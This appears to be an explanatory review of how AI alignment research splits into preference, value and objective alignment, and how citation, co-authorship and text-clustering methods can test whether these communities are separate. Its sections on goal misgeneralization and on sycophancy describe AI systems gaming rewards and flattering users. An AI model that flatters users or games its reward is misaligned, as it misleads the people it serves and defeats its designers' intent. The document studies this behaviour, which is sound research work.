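# How Separate Are the Research Communities Working on AI Alignment? Evidence from Citations, Co-authorship and Topic Clusters

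## What are the three kinds of alignment research?

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as people intend, or as they ought to. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we should make sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. The term now covers at least three kinds of research. Preference alignment trains models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots, to produce outputs that people prefer. Value alignment is ethics-oriented research on which values, and whose, AI should respect, though many papers use the phrase more loosely. Objective alignment is safety-oriented research on whether a capable AI system pursues the goals its designers intended.

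A simple way to tell such projects apart comes from Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who speaks of it owes an answer to two questions: what is being aligned, and to what? The paper picks out three broad answers, which it calls ideals:

- **Task Reliability:** an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do. What counts is behaviour that developers can measure locally, and the standard is their own intentions.
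- **Social Judiciousness:** a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the settings where people deploy it, cause or worsen undesirable trends in society.
- **Takeover Avoidance:** a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The concern here is with future systems of general or superhuman intelligence.

The scheme grew out of an informal essay, *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (Grietzer, 2024), which drew on Jha's unpublished notes. Jha and her co-authors arrived at the ideals by conceptual argument and did not count papers, so the scheme is not evidence of which researchers read each other's work. Each ideal closely but imperfectly matches one of the three kinds of research.

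### Preference alignment

The training methods used in preference alignment are called preference tuning. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training then moves the model towards the answers they picked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the language model currently ranks in the wrong order.

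*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, is typical of this literature. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived the method mathematically and then tested it on controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO did as well as RLHF or better, and was much simpler to run. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

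Jha and her co-authors treat this sort of fine-tuning as one subtype of Task Reliability, which is a much wider ideal. A vision model that describes pictures accurately is aligned in their sense, even if nobody ever compared two of its descriptions.

The target is also less clear than "developer intentions" suggests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They report that the preferences came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time and followed instructions that the researchers had written. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers. The researchers therefore claim to have aligned the model with a specific group of people, not with "human values" in general.

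### Value alignment

That disclaimer is roughly where value alignment begins. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a typical argument. It says that most alignment work treats preferences as an adequate stand-in for values, but that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. It also argues that a single numerical scale cannot represent values that a person is unable to trade off against each other, and that rational choice theory does not settle which preferences are acceptable. The paper instead proposes aligning an AI system with normative standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

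The method here is philosophical argument, and some of the venues are far outside machine learning. Foster's 2023 essay on "thick" alignment, which Jha and her co-authors classify under Social Judiciousness, appeared in the journal *Public Culture*. Alondra Nelson gave a keynote on the same idea that year at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

Social Judiciousness is the ideal closest to proposals for how to choose good standards, but it starts from harms, such as biased training data or powerful people using AI to manipulate others. Those proposals have a positive goal, which is partly why Jha and her co-authors leave some value-oriented programmes, such as "collective" alignment, outside their scheme. They also note that researchers often raise concerns about social harms without using the word "alignment". A paper count based on a keyword search for "alignment"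 will therefore miss that work.

### Objective alignment

Objective alignment has a different origin. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that machines far more intelligent than people could threaten human existence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned this concern into a technical agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted.

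A typical paper in this line of work is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (di Langosco et al., ICML 2022). Researchers train an agent under one set of conditions, change the conditions, and see what the agent still pursues. For example, an agent that always found its reward at the far end of a maze may have learned to run to the far end, in which case it will keep doing so after the reward has moved. Newer work raises the same concern about language models. Betley and colleagues reported at ICML 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can leave it broadly misaligned.

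The match with Takeover Avoidance is loose because a maze runner with the wrong goal poses no risk of takeover. Jha and her co-authors point out that researchers have no generally superhuman system to experiment on, so they study the "goals" or "preferences" of present systems as a proxy. Confusingly, the paper proposes to call this proxy "Preference Alignment". These preferences are the machine's own, and research on them belongs under objective alignment. Safety research also covers more than objectives. Roytburg and Miller list AI control, which constrains harmful behaviour, and interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings.

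| Kind | What is being aligned? | To what? | Nearest ideal | Typical method and venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alignment | A model's outputs | People's choices between answers | Task Reliability | Training on compared answers; Rafailov and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023 |
| Value alignment | AI systems in their social roles | Ethical and social standards | Social Judiciousness | Conceptual argument; Foster, *Public Culture* 2023 |
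| Objective alignment | The goals a capable system pursues | The goals its designers intended | Takeover Avoidance | Tests under changed conditions; di Langosco and colleagues, ICML 2022 |

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) divides alignment into two problems instead of three: specifying what behaviour is desirable, and steering systems technically so that they comply. Preference and objective alignment would both fall mostly under steering.

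### How the term spread

According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), "alignment" in language processing used to mean linking corresponding elements, such as the words of a Chinese sentence and those of its English translation.

The present sense of "alignment" comes from people who worried about advanced AI, and most of what we know about its origins comes from their recollections. A chronology in the forum thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces it to a longer phrase, "the value alignment problem", in a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (Russell 2014, in *Of myths and moonshine*, on the website Edge.org). It also mentions a 2002 paper that used the term "value alignment", but hardly anyone cited that paper.

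Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, remembers the order of events a little differently. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, he recalls that Russell suggested the word to MIRI before anyone used it publicly. Another participant in the thread asked Russell, who said he had not coined the name, so it remains unclear who did. Bensinger says MIRI dropped "value" from the name so that readers would not mistake the problem of teaching values to a machine for the whole of alignment.

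Jha and her co-authors trace the phrase "AI alignment" to writing from around 2016 by Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and others in the Takeover Avoidance tradition. The forum history then lists a newsletter and the Alignment Forum in 2018, followed in 2020 by a Wikipedia article under the new name and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*.

InstructGPT gave the word a more everyday meaning. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that large language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and so "these models are not aligned with their users". Here misalignment is a fault in a product that customers already use. But two people who already used the word co-wrote the paper: Christiano, who had by then renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment", and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team. By 2025, *Foundations of Large Language Models* had a chapter on alignment,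 organised around training on instructions and training on human preferences.

### One chatbot, three verdicts

Suppose a chatbot praises its users' weak essays and agrees with their mistaken claims, a habit researchers call sycophancy. How bad is that?

A sycophantic model may be doing rather well by the standard of preference alignment. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, as did models trained to predict human preferences. Selecting the highest-rated of several answers produced more sycophancy when the ratings came from the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 than when they came from one designed to avoid sycophancy.

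Newer evidence suggests the effect is smaller. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade answers in three collections of human comparisons. The model matched human judgements about 92% of the time. For each collection, they took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which used crowdworkers, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement occurred when the user was right. Agreeable answers can therefore have an advantage, but its size depends on who is judging and on the topic.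 When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

The votes do not settle whether a chatbot is value-aligned. If the right standard is what a good assistant owes the person it serves, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, then a chatbot that endorses a false belief has failed even if the user is delighted. The measurement above already depends on such a judgement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as *inappropriate* agreement, and they had to set rules for which claims an assistant should correct and which, such as religious ones, it should not mark as simply true or false.

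A researcher on objective alignment would treat the flattery as a clue that training may have produced a system that seeks approval instead of the helpful one its designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists sycophancy as a major form of reward hacking, since a model can learn that agreement earns reward whether or not the answer is accurate. But *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that while some researchers call the behaviour "specification gaming", which suggests a flaw in what training rewards, others call it an "agreeableness bias". Bhattacharjee and colleagues also raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models without any training, just by placing a profile of the user before the question. How much a chatbot flatters therefore does not directly measure a fixed goal inside it.

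The three verdicts rest on different evidence, and a researcher could spend a career on one without needing the other two. But a single paper can address all three. The InstructGPT paper trained a model on human comparisons, asked whose preferences it was serving, cited the philosopher Iason Gabriel on how preferences differ from values, and presented RLHF as a building block for aligning superhuman systems. This is only one paper, and its authors had unusually close ties to the people who popularised the term "alignment", so it doesn't show whether researchers who use the term generally read, cite and work with one another.

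## How can citation data show that research communities are separate?

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, can help show whether research communities are separate, because researchers leave a record of whom they cite and whom they write with. A bibliometric study turns that record into a graph whose nodes are papers or people, with links between pairs of them. Most studies use one of five kinds of link. The choice matters because two groups can have few links of one kind and many of another.

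### Five kinds of link

A direct citation links a paper to a work in its reference list. For example, the InstructGPT paper's citation of Iason Gabriel links preference alignment to value alignment. Direct citations are the plainest evidence in the data that one researcher's work reached another, and the only links with a direction. But researchers also cite work out of courtesy or to disagree with it. A philosopher who attacks RLHF will cite many of the same papers as an engineer who uses it. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, decided against using citations partly because they are a noisy signal of how researchers receive a work. Reading the sentence around each citation would help to separate use from criticism, but that requires the paper's text. Huang and Li (2024), in *A Survey of Decomposition-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective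 Optimization*, mapped 5,404 papers that cite one optimisation algorithm, but could get these sentences for only 3,561 of them.

Co-citation links two papers when a later paper cites both, and the link grows stronger with each later paper that does so. It is evidence that later authors thought the two papers belonged in the same discussion, even if the people who wrote them had never heard of each other. A new paper has no co-citations until somebody cites it, which is why Xie and Waltman (2023), in *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping*, consider the method best for older work. This is a drawback for studying alignment, where much of the literature is recent.

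Bibliographic coupling links two papers that share references, and the strength of the link is the number they share. It can be measured from the day a paper appears. It shows a common background, which may be very thin, as when two papers share only a reference to a famous language model.

Co-citation and coupling also produce far more links than direct citation. *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2018) reports about 600 million direct citations in one large database, against roughly 30 billion co-citation links and 100 billion coupling links. *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer* (2017) gives two reasons for preferring direct citation: the number of indirect links, and the fact that they probably indicate less accurately whether two papers are related. *A principled methodology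 for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications* (2019) describes a compromise that adds up all three kinds of link and gives direct citations extra weight.

Co-authorship links people who have written a paper together. It is good evidence of collaboration but not of who reads whose work, since two rival laboratories may study each other's papers closely without ever writing one together. Roytburg and Miller chose it to measure collaboration, and they accept that it misses influence through citations. Large teams can also distort the measure. A paper with 50 authors links 1,225 pairs of people, many of whom may hardly know each other. Huang and Li therefore divide the weight of each shared paper by its number of authors.

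Finally, a study can link papers whose text is similar. It may count the words that two abstracts have in common, or use a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how close the lists are. Similar text is evidence that papers share a subject and vocabulary, but it does not show that their authors have had any contact. Vocabulary can also mislead, because papers use words such as "alignment" in different senses.

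### How an algorithm finds communities

One way to look for separate communities is to use an algorithm to divide a citation graph into clusters. Ai, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) did this for research on charities and volunteering in *Constructing the Field of Philanthropic and Nonprofit Studies*. They collected 60,917 articles using a list of 19 journals and 169 keywords, then checked samples by hand and found about 94% of the sampled articles relevant. Each article became a node and each citation an undirected link. The Leiden algorithm then divided the graph into 20 clusters, ranging from 299 to 6,779 articles. To name the clusters, they gave a language model each cluster's distinctive terms and most central titles five times and combined the answers by hand.

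About 30% of the articles neither cited nor were cited by any other article in the collection, so they were left out of the clustering. This matters a lot for a study of separation, because the method discards the most isolated papers before measuring isolation. It may not matter much for a map of the main topics.

Leiden and its predecessor, Louvain, usually work by maximising a score called modularity. The score compares the number of links inside each community with the number that chance would put there. Let *L* be the number of links in the whole graph. For each community, let *l* be the number of links inside it, and *d* the total number of links attached to its papers, counting each internal link twice because it has two ends there. Then modularity is

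Q = the sum, over all communities, of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the community. The second is the share that would fall inside it if we cut every link in half and joined the halves at random. A community with 20% of all link ends would get 4% of the links at random, so if it actually contains 15%, it adds 0.11 to the score. Putting the whole graph into one community gives a score of zero.

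Trying every possible division would take far too long, so Louvain improves the score in small steps:

1. It puts every paper in a community of its own.
2. It takes the papers one at a time and moves each into whichever neighbouring community raises Q the most, until no move helps.
3. It turns each community into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph, stopping when Q no longer rises.

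Louvain can move a paper that held a community together into a different community, leaving the original in two unconnected pieces. Leiden avoids this flaw by refining communities before merging them, so that each one stays connected.

Both algorithms search for groups with many internal links, so finding groups that cite mostly themselves is weak evidence of separation. Even a random graph has some division with a positive score. Chandrasekharan, Zaka and colleagues (2020) took two precautions in *Finding Scientific Communities In Citation Graphs*, a study of about 2.16 million publications in and around immunology. They compared their clusters with random sets of papers of the same size, which were much less self-contained. They also ran two unrelated clustering methods and kept only clusters that both had found almost identically. They measured this by Jaccard similarity, the number of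 papers two groups share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them, and required a score above 0.9. For example, a cluster of 190 papers on the influenza virus passed because the other method had found a cluster of 194 papers with a similarity of 0.96.

### Why small communities can vanish

*Resolution limit in community detection*, by Fortunato and Barthélemy, shows that maximising modularity can merge small communities that are perfectly distinct, depending on the size of the whole graph.

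Merging two communities raises Q whenever the number of links between them is greater than the number expected by chance, which is the product of their *d* values divided by 2L. As the graph grows, L grows and the expected number shrinks. Once it falls below one, a single citation between the two communities is enough for merging to raise Q. If each community has *l* internal links and hardly any others, *d* is about 2*l*, and this happens when *l* is smaller than √(L/2). *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) gives the same threshold, and adds that larger communities can also be merged if they have many links to the rest of the graph.

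The standard illustration, which *An Approach for Detecting Dynamic Communities in Social Networks* (2022) reproduces, is a ring of cliques, which are groups in which everyone has a link to everyone else. Suppose there are 30 cliques of five papers each, with one link from each clique to the next. The correct division into 30 groups scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs scores 0.888, so the algorithm should choose the wrong division. The same thesis traces the problem to the chance term, which assumes that any node could link to any other. Citation networks don't fit that assumption, because researchers do not choose their references from the whole of science.

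In a graph with 1.45 million citations, the threshold is about 850 internal links. A small literature on value alignment might well fall below that in a graph of all machine learning. The algorithm could then merge it into a larger neighbouring cluster, and an analyst could mistake the merger for evidence of integration.

Analysts usually respond by multiplying the chance term by a number called the resolution parameter. Values above 1 produce more and smaller communities, and values below 1 produce fewer and larger ones. This helps, but *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) tested the approach on artificial graphs whose true communities were known, and found that often no value of the parameter recovered them. A value high enough to separate the small communities can break up the large ones. In practice, people choose the value by judgement. Xie and Waltman tried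 values from 0.7 to 1.5 for their map of heart research and settled on 0.9 after inspecting the results, whereas Huang and Li used 3, which gave them about as many communities as they had topics.

### Do text and citations give the same groups?

If the three kinds of alignment research were clearly separate, clustering the papers by text might produce the same groups as clustering them by citations. Studies of other fields suggest that the two methods only partly agree.

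Xie and Waltman report the weakest agreement. They compared two maps of 433,642 papers on cardiovascular disease. One had 40 topics from a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together. The other had 142 clusters from a classification of the wider scientific literature by direct citation. With few exceptions, no cluster contained more than a third of a topic's papers, and no topic contained more than a third of a cluster's papers.

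Some of that mismatch comes from the way the two methods count papers. The topic model treats each paper as a mixture of topics, so a paper that is 40% about heart failure adds only 0.4 to the overlap, whereas the citation method puts the whole paper in one cluster. At a coarser scale, the two maps were fairly similar. Each had three broad regions, and in both, physiology was closer to risk factors than to surgery. The result is less discouraging than it first seems, because asking whether alignment has three broad parts only requires a map at this coarser scale. But we shouldn't trust either method to place a particular paper.

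Agreement was better in Huang and Li's study of optimisation research. They clustered abstracts with BERTopic, a program that groups papers with similar embeddings, and clustered citations with the Louvain algorithm. The Jaccard similarity between matching groups was 0.77, 0.65 and 0.57 in the three examples they give, but the typical match may be worse. Some citation communities had no obvious counterpart among the text topics. The largest contained papers on algorithms modelled on whales, wolves, bats and other animals, some of which BERTopic had treated as separate topics. BERTopic also often grouped papers by practical application where the citation communities grouped them by method, such as heuristics.

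Huang and Li's explanation is that text shows what a paper is about, while citations show which methods it builds on. If that holds for alignment, a safety paper that experiments with RLHF could be grouped with other safety papers based on its abstract and with preference-tuning papers based on its references, and both groupings would be valid.

Koneru, Rench McCauley and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of scientific literature as metastable knowledge states*, also found partial overlap among 19,177 papers from 62 journals, mostly in the social sciences. In every year from 2011 to 2018, only some text clusters had a matching citation community. They counted a Jaccard similarity above 0.1 as a match, a low standard that two groups of 100 papers would meet by sharing 19. Their text model had also been trained using citations, which should have made matches more likely. Some clusters still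 had no match, which is fairly good evidence that text and citations carry different information.

Text clustering works worst when papers share the same vocabulary. In *LR-Robot*, Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used BERTopic to cluster 12,666 abstracts on pricing financial options. It could not place 5,298 of them in any topic, and it split papers on Monte Carlo simulation across three topics because they applied the method to different products. When the researchers grouped the topics into larger families, quantum algorithms and neural networks ended up in the same branch. Clustering alignment research may well be difficult for the same reason, since its parts share so much vocabulary.

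### Labelling papers first

The alternative is to define the groups in advance, label every paper, and count the citations within and between groups. Clustering finds groups in the data, while labelling tests whether predefined groups are separate. If papers on preference alignment cite papers on objective alignment as often as they cite each other, the counts will show that the two groups are not separate, whereas a clustering algorithm would draw its boundaries somewhere else.

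Wei and colleagues used this method after BERTopic failed. Experts defined the categories and wrote rules for borderline cases, and a language model applied them to every abstract. To check the labels, the researchers labelled 1,000 papers by hand. They scored each model with F1, which penalises both missed papers and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best models scored about 0.82 on the yes-or-no question of whether a paper develops or compares a pricing model. The best score was 0.64 on the harder task of assigning papers to eight modelling approaches. Five models tended to fail on the same papers, which suggests that the abstracts were ambiguous. Sorting papers into preference, value and objective alignment is probably closer to the harder task.

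Random errors in labeling papers make research communities look closer than they are. Suppose two groups of equal size never cite each other, but a random 10% of their papers are mislabeled. Then 18% of their references will appear to go to the other group, because a reference looks like a link between groups whenever exactly one of the two papers it connects is mislabeled. Labeling can also exaggerate separation if the person or program assigning the labels looks at who cites whom, since some of the measured separation will then come from the labeling method itself.

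### A worked example

Once the papers have labels, we can count the citations within and between groups in a cross-citation matrix. The numbers below are invented. P stands for preference alignment, V for value alignment and O for objective alignment. Each row shows how often one group's papers cite each group.

| Citing group | To P | To V | To O | References made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7,200 | 240 | 560 | 8,000 |
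| V | 600 | 750 | 150 | 1,500 |
| O | 1,000 | 100 | 1,400 | 2,500 |
| **References received** | 8,800 | 1,090 | 2,110 | 12,000 |

In P, 90% of references (7,200 of 8,000) are to papers from the same community, compared with 50% in V and 56% in O. By this measure alone, P looks closed and the other two look fairly open.

But P receives 8,800 of the 12,000 references, or 73%. If its authors paid no attention to group and simply cited in proportion to how often everyone cites each group, they would still keep 73% of their references at home. The expected count for any cell is the row total times the column total, divided by 12,000. For P's references to itself this gives 8,000 × 8,800 / 12,000, or about 5,867. The observed count is 7,200, so the observed-to-expected ratio is only 1.23. For V the expected count is about 136 and the observed count is 750, a ratio of 5.5. For O the ratio is 3.2.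 Here are the ratios for all nine cells:

| Citing group | To P | To V | To O |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.23 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| V | 0.55 | 5.5 | 0.57 |
| O | 0.55 | 0.44 | 3.2 |

Most of P's 90% therefore reflects its size. Size also affects the share of references that one group sends to another. V sends 40% of its references to P, but the ratio is 0.55, so V cites P about half as often as P's share of all citations would predict. P sends only 3% of its references to V, and the ratio is 0.33, so P cites V about a third as often as V's small share of all citations would predict. Relative to expectation, V cites P more than P cites V, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 40% and 3%.

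A group as large as P cannot have an in-group ratio much above 1, however inward-looking it is. With these totals, P's ratio could not exceed 1.36 even if P never cited anyone else, so its ratio of 1.23 is not evidence of openness. References to work outside the group are a better measure. P makes 800 of these, where we would expect 2,133, a ratio of 0.38. The equivalent ratios for V and O are 0.55 and 0.53. By this measure, P is the most inward-looking of the three, although its raw in-group share of 90% is poor evidence for this because it partly reflects P's size.

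The number of communities we find in the matrix also depends on the resolution parameter. If we ignore the direction of citations and leave the parameter at 1, three communities score highest: keeping the three groups apart gives a modularity of 0.24, merging V with O gives 0.22, and treating everything as one community gives 0. If we lower the parameter to 0.4, a single community scores higher than three on the same citations, at 0.60 against 0.56.

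Removing the direction also combines P's 240 references to V and V's 600 references to P into a single total of 840, which hides which group cites the other more. Wei and colleagues found this sort of imbalance in real data. They took the 200 most influential papers on option pricing and ranked them again using only the citations from one specialism at a time. Papers on market imperfections rose by an average of 56 places when ranked by citations from behavioural research, while behavioural papers rose by just 2 when ranked by citations from market-imperfections research. They conclude that behavioural research depends on market-imperfections research and not the reverse. However, only six of the 200 papers concerned market imperfections, so the exact size of the gap is not very reliable.

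### Comparing the data with chance

The expected counts above come from a simple formula. Many other measures have no such formula, so researchers use a null model. They randomise part of the network many times, measure each random version, and check whether the real network differs clearly from them. Roytburg and Miller used two null models, with 1,000 random versions of each.

In the first, they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among authors. Every author kept the same collaborators, so the network's structure and the number of people with each label stayed the same. The shuffling removed only the connection between a person's label and their place in the network. If the real figure is similar to the shuffled ones, the division into safety and ethics does not explain it.

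In the second, they rewired the links so that each author kept the same number of links but with randomly chosen partners. This removes the pattern of who works with whom. If a figure stays about the same after rewiring, the presence of some very well-connected people could be enough to produce it.

One of Roytburg and Miller's results shows why it is worth using both shuffled labels and rewired links. They found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so the same few people would connect almost any two groups in this network, and only about five percentage points have to do with safety and ethics in particular. That difference is statistically significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the difference is large. With rewired links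 the figure fell to 38.3%, so real collaboration runs through a few central people more than their numbers of links would require.

Homophily, the share of links that stay within a community, also needs to be compared with its value in the random networks. The 83.1% reported for co-authorship means little until we know that value.

The two models can disagree when a few papers receive a large share of all citations. Suppose P contains one paper that everybody cites. Shuffling often moves that paper to another group, so the shuffled networks don't account for P having it, and V's many references to it look like a special interest in P. Rewiring keeps the paper in P with all its citations, so it accounts for the paper's popularity. The expected counts in the worked example do too, because they use the number of references each group actually receives.

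In their simplest form, neither model accounts for publication dates. A paper from 2021 cannot cite one from 2024, but a rewired network may contain that link. If one community is much younger than another, the older one will seem to ignore it. Restricting the swaps to cited papers from the same year would largely solve this. Randomisation cannot make up for papers and references missing from the database.

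### What an island would look like

A research community is separate if it cites itself much more than its size predicts, and if it cites every other group, and is cited by each of them, far less than expected. This pattern should hold against both null models and under reasonable changes to the labels or the resolution parameter. Otherwise, the apparent separation may just result from the analyst's choices.

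V in the worked example has the first feature, with an in-group ratio of 5.5, but largely lacks the second. Half of its references go to other groups, and it cites both of them at more than half the expected rate. V is better described as a small field with strong internal ties that cites its neighbours more than they cite it. To be an island, V would have to send P only about 30 of its 1,500 references and receive about 10 of P's 8,000, which would bring both ratios down to around 0.03 or less. There is no natural cut-off between these cases. Ordinary specialisation could easily produce a ratio of 0.5, but a ratio of 0.03 in both directions would be hard to explain without separation.

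Two groups can be separate by one kind of link and connected by another. If they never write together but cite each other at the expected rate, they read each other's work. If their papers have similar text but hardly any citations between them, the groups may be unknowingly duplicating each other's work. And if later authors often cite the two groups together although the groups don't cite each other, those later authors have made the connection.

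## What groups appear when the safety literature is clustered?

Objective alignment is hard to map because it has no conference proceedings to collect papers from. AI safety, the wider field it belongs to, has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They used the full proceedings of two conferences to study AI ethics, but for safety they started with 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from the websites of research groups and individual researchers. Anyone mapping the field must first decide what counts as safety research, and the groups they find depend heavily on that decision.

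If objective alignment were one community, it should form at least a roughly separate group on a map of safety research. Researchers have drawn such maps from citations, text and co-authorship.

### Citation clusters

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched for research on interpretability, robustness and reward learning in the Map of Science, which groups papers from all the sciences into clusters by their citations to one another. The map comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, where they worked. Robustness research tries to keep AI systems reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. In reward learning, a system learns its objective from people's behaviour or feedback, as the reward model in RLHF does, so designers don't have to write the objective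 down.

They chose their clusters in three steps:

1. They drew up keywords such as "adversarial example", "human feedback" and "corrigibility", and listed every cluster in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. This gave 42 clusters.
2. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and dropped clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction and electronic health records. This left 13.
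3. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped those in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% | Inputs designed to make a model fail |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% | Explaining neural networks |
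| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% | Robots that learn from people |

Toner and Acharya considered robustness the most cohesive area. A single cluster of 4,406 papers dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Reward learning fitted the idea of AI safety less well. All three of its clusters were in human-robot interaction research, and the most cited work was a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstrations. Much of this research seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to their users. The reward-learning shares in the table may also be too high, because an appendix to the same brief gives 56% instead of 81% for one cluster and 59% instead of 62% for another.

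For objective alignment, the most interesting cluster is one that Toner and Acharya described only in an appendix, because fewer than half of its 1,268 papers were AI papers. About 41% seemed relevant to AI safety, and they called the cluster a "grab bag". Its most cited works were Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned reward hacking into a technical problem, yet it shared a cluster with books about the future of AI, while research on how machines learn rewards was elsewhere on the map.

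Toner and Acharya don't report how often papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning cite one another. The three areas occupy different clusters, but this is only weak evidence that they rarely cite one another, because the map divides AI research very finely. It has nearly 2,000 clusters made up mostly of AI papers, averaging roughly 950 papers each, and even the single topic of adversarial examples appears in all three robustness clusters.

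The method's main weakness is that it selects whole clusters, so it finds only topics large enough to dominate a cluster and misses papers scattered among other subjects. Toner and Acharya give the example of reward-learning papers that use deep reinforcement learning, which might sit in an ordinary reinforcement-learning cluster. The brief is also dated. It came out in February 2022, just before the InstructGPT paper, and its clusters no longer exist in their original form because CSET had already rebuilt the map in August 2021.

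### Later figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, has published newer figures. In April 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the number of safety articles from 2017 to 2022 at about 30,000, or 2% of AI research. The prominent, fast-growing clusters it listed included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data). A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, still about 2% of AI research, with growth of 312% over the period.

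Toner and Acharya had estimated less than 1%, but we can't read the difference as growth, because ETO counts differently. Its staff labelled articles by hand, then used a classifier to apply their definition to the English-language AI literature. They defined safety research as work that helps AI systems do what their makers intend with few harmful side effects. This includes work on bias, explainability, reward specification and alignment with human values, but normally excludes research agendas and arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. Applied strictly, the definition would include a paper on testing a car's vision system and might exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which is largely a research agenda.

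The resulting field looks very different from the one people in objective alignment would describe. In ETO's ranking of companies for 2019 to 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were both outside the top ten, while the engineering firm Robert Bosch came eighth with 93 articles and Baidu tenth with 76.

The estimates also change between editions. American organisations contributed to 30% of the articles from 2018 to 2023, but to only 21% of those from 2019 to 2024. Their article count fell from roughly 13,500 to 11,829, even though the later period replaces 2018 with 2024, when far more people were working on AI. The drop more likely reflects a change in ETO's data or classifier than a collapse in American research.

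A related search shows how much the choice of keywords matters. According to ETO's *Who cares about trust?*, Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco searched for "trustworthy AI" using terms from a risk management framework by NIST, the American standards agency. They kept clusters in which at least 25% of the articles matched, a lower threshold than the 40% Toner and Acharya had used for relevance. They found 18 clusters with 29,858 articles from the previous five years. CSET's *Summary of Who Cares About Trust?* lists adversarial attacks, speech recognition, algorithmic fairness, differential privacy and robotics among the subjects. Someone starting from these clusters could conclude that safety and ethics are one broad field, although ethics hardly appears in the eight clusters of 2022.

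### Text clusters

Much of the writing on objective alignment appears on internet forums, which citation databases mostly don't cover. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried to include it in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They collected books, blogs, wikis and interview transcripts, but their main analysis used only 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv preprints. They found the preprints through existing bibliographies, a newsletter and their own searches.

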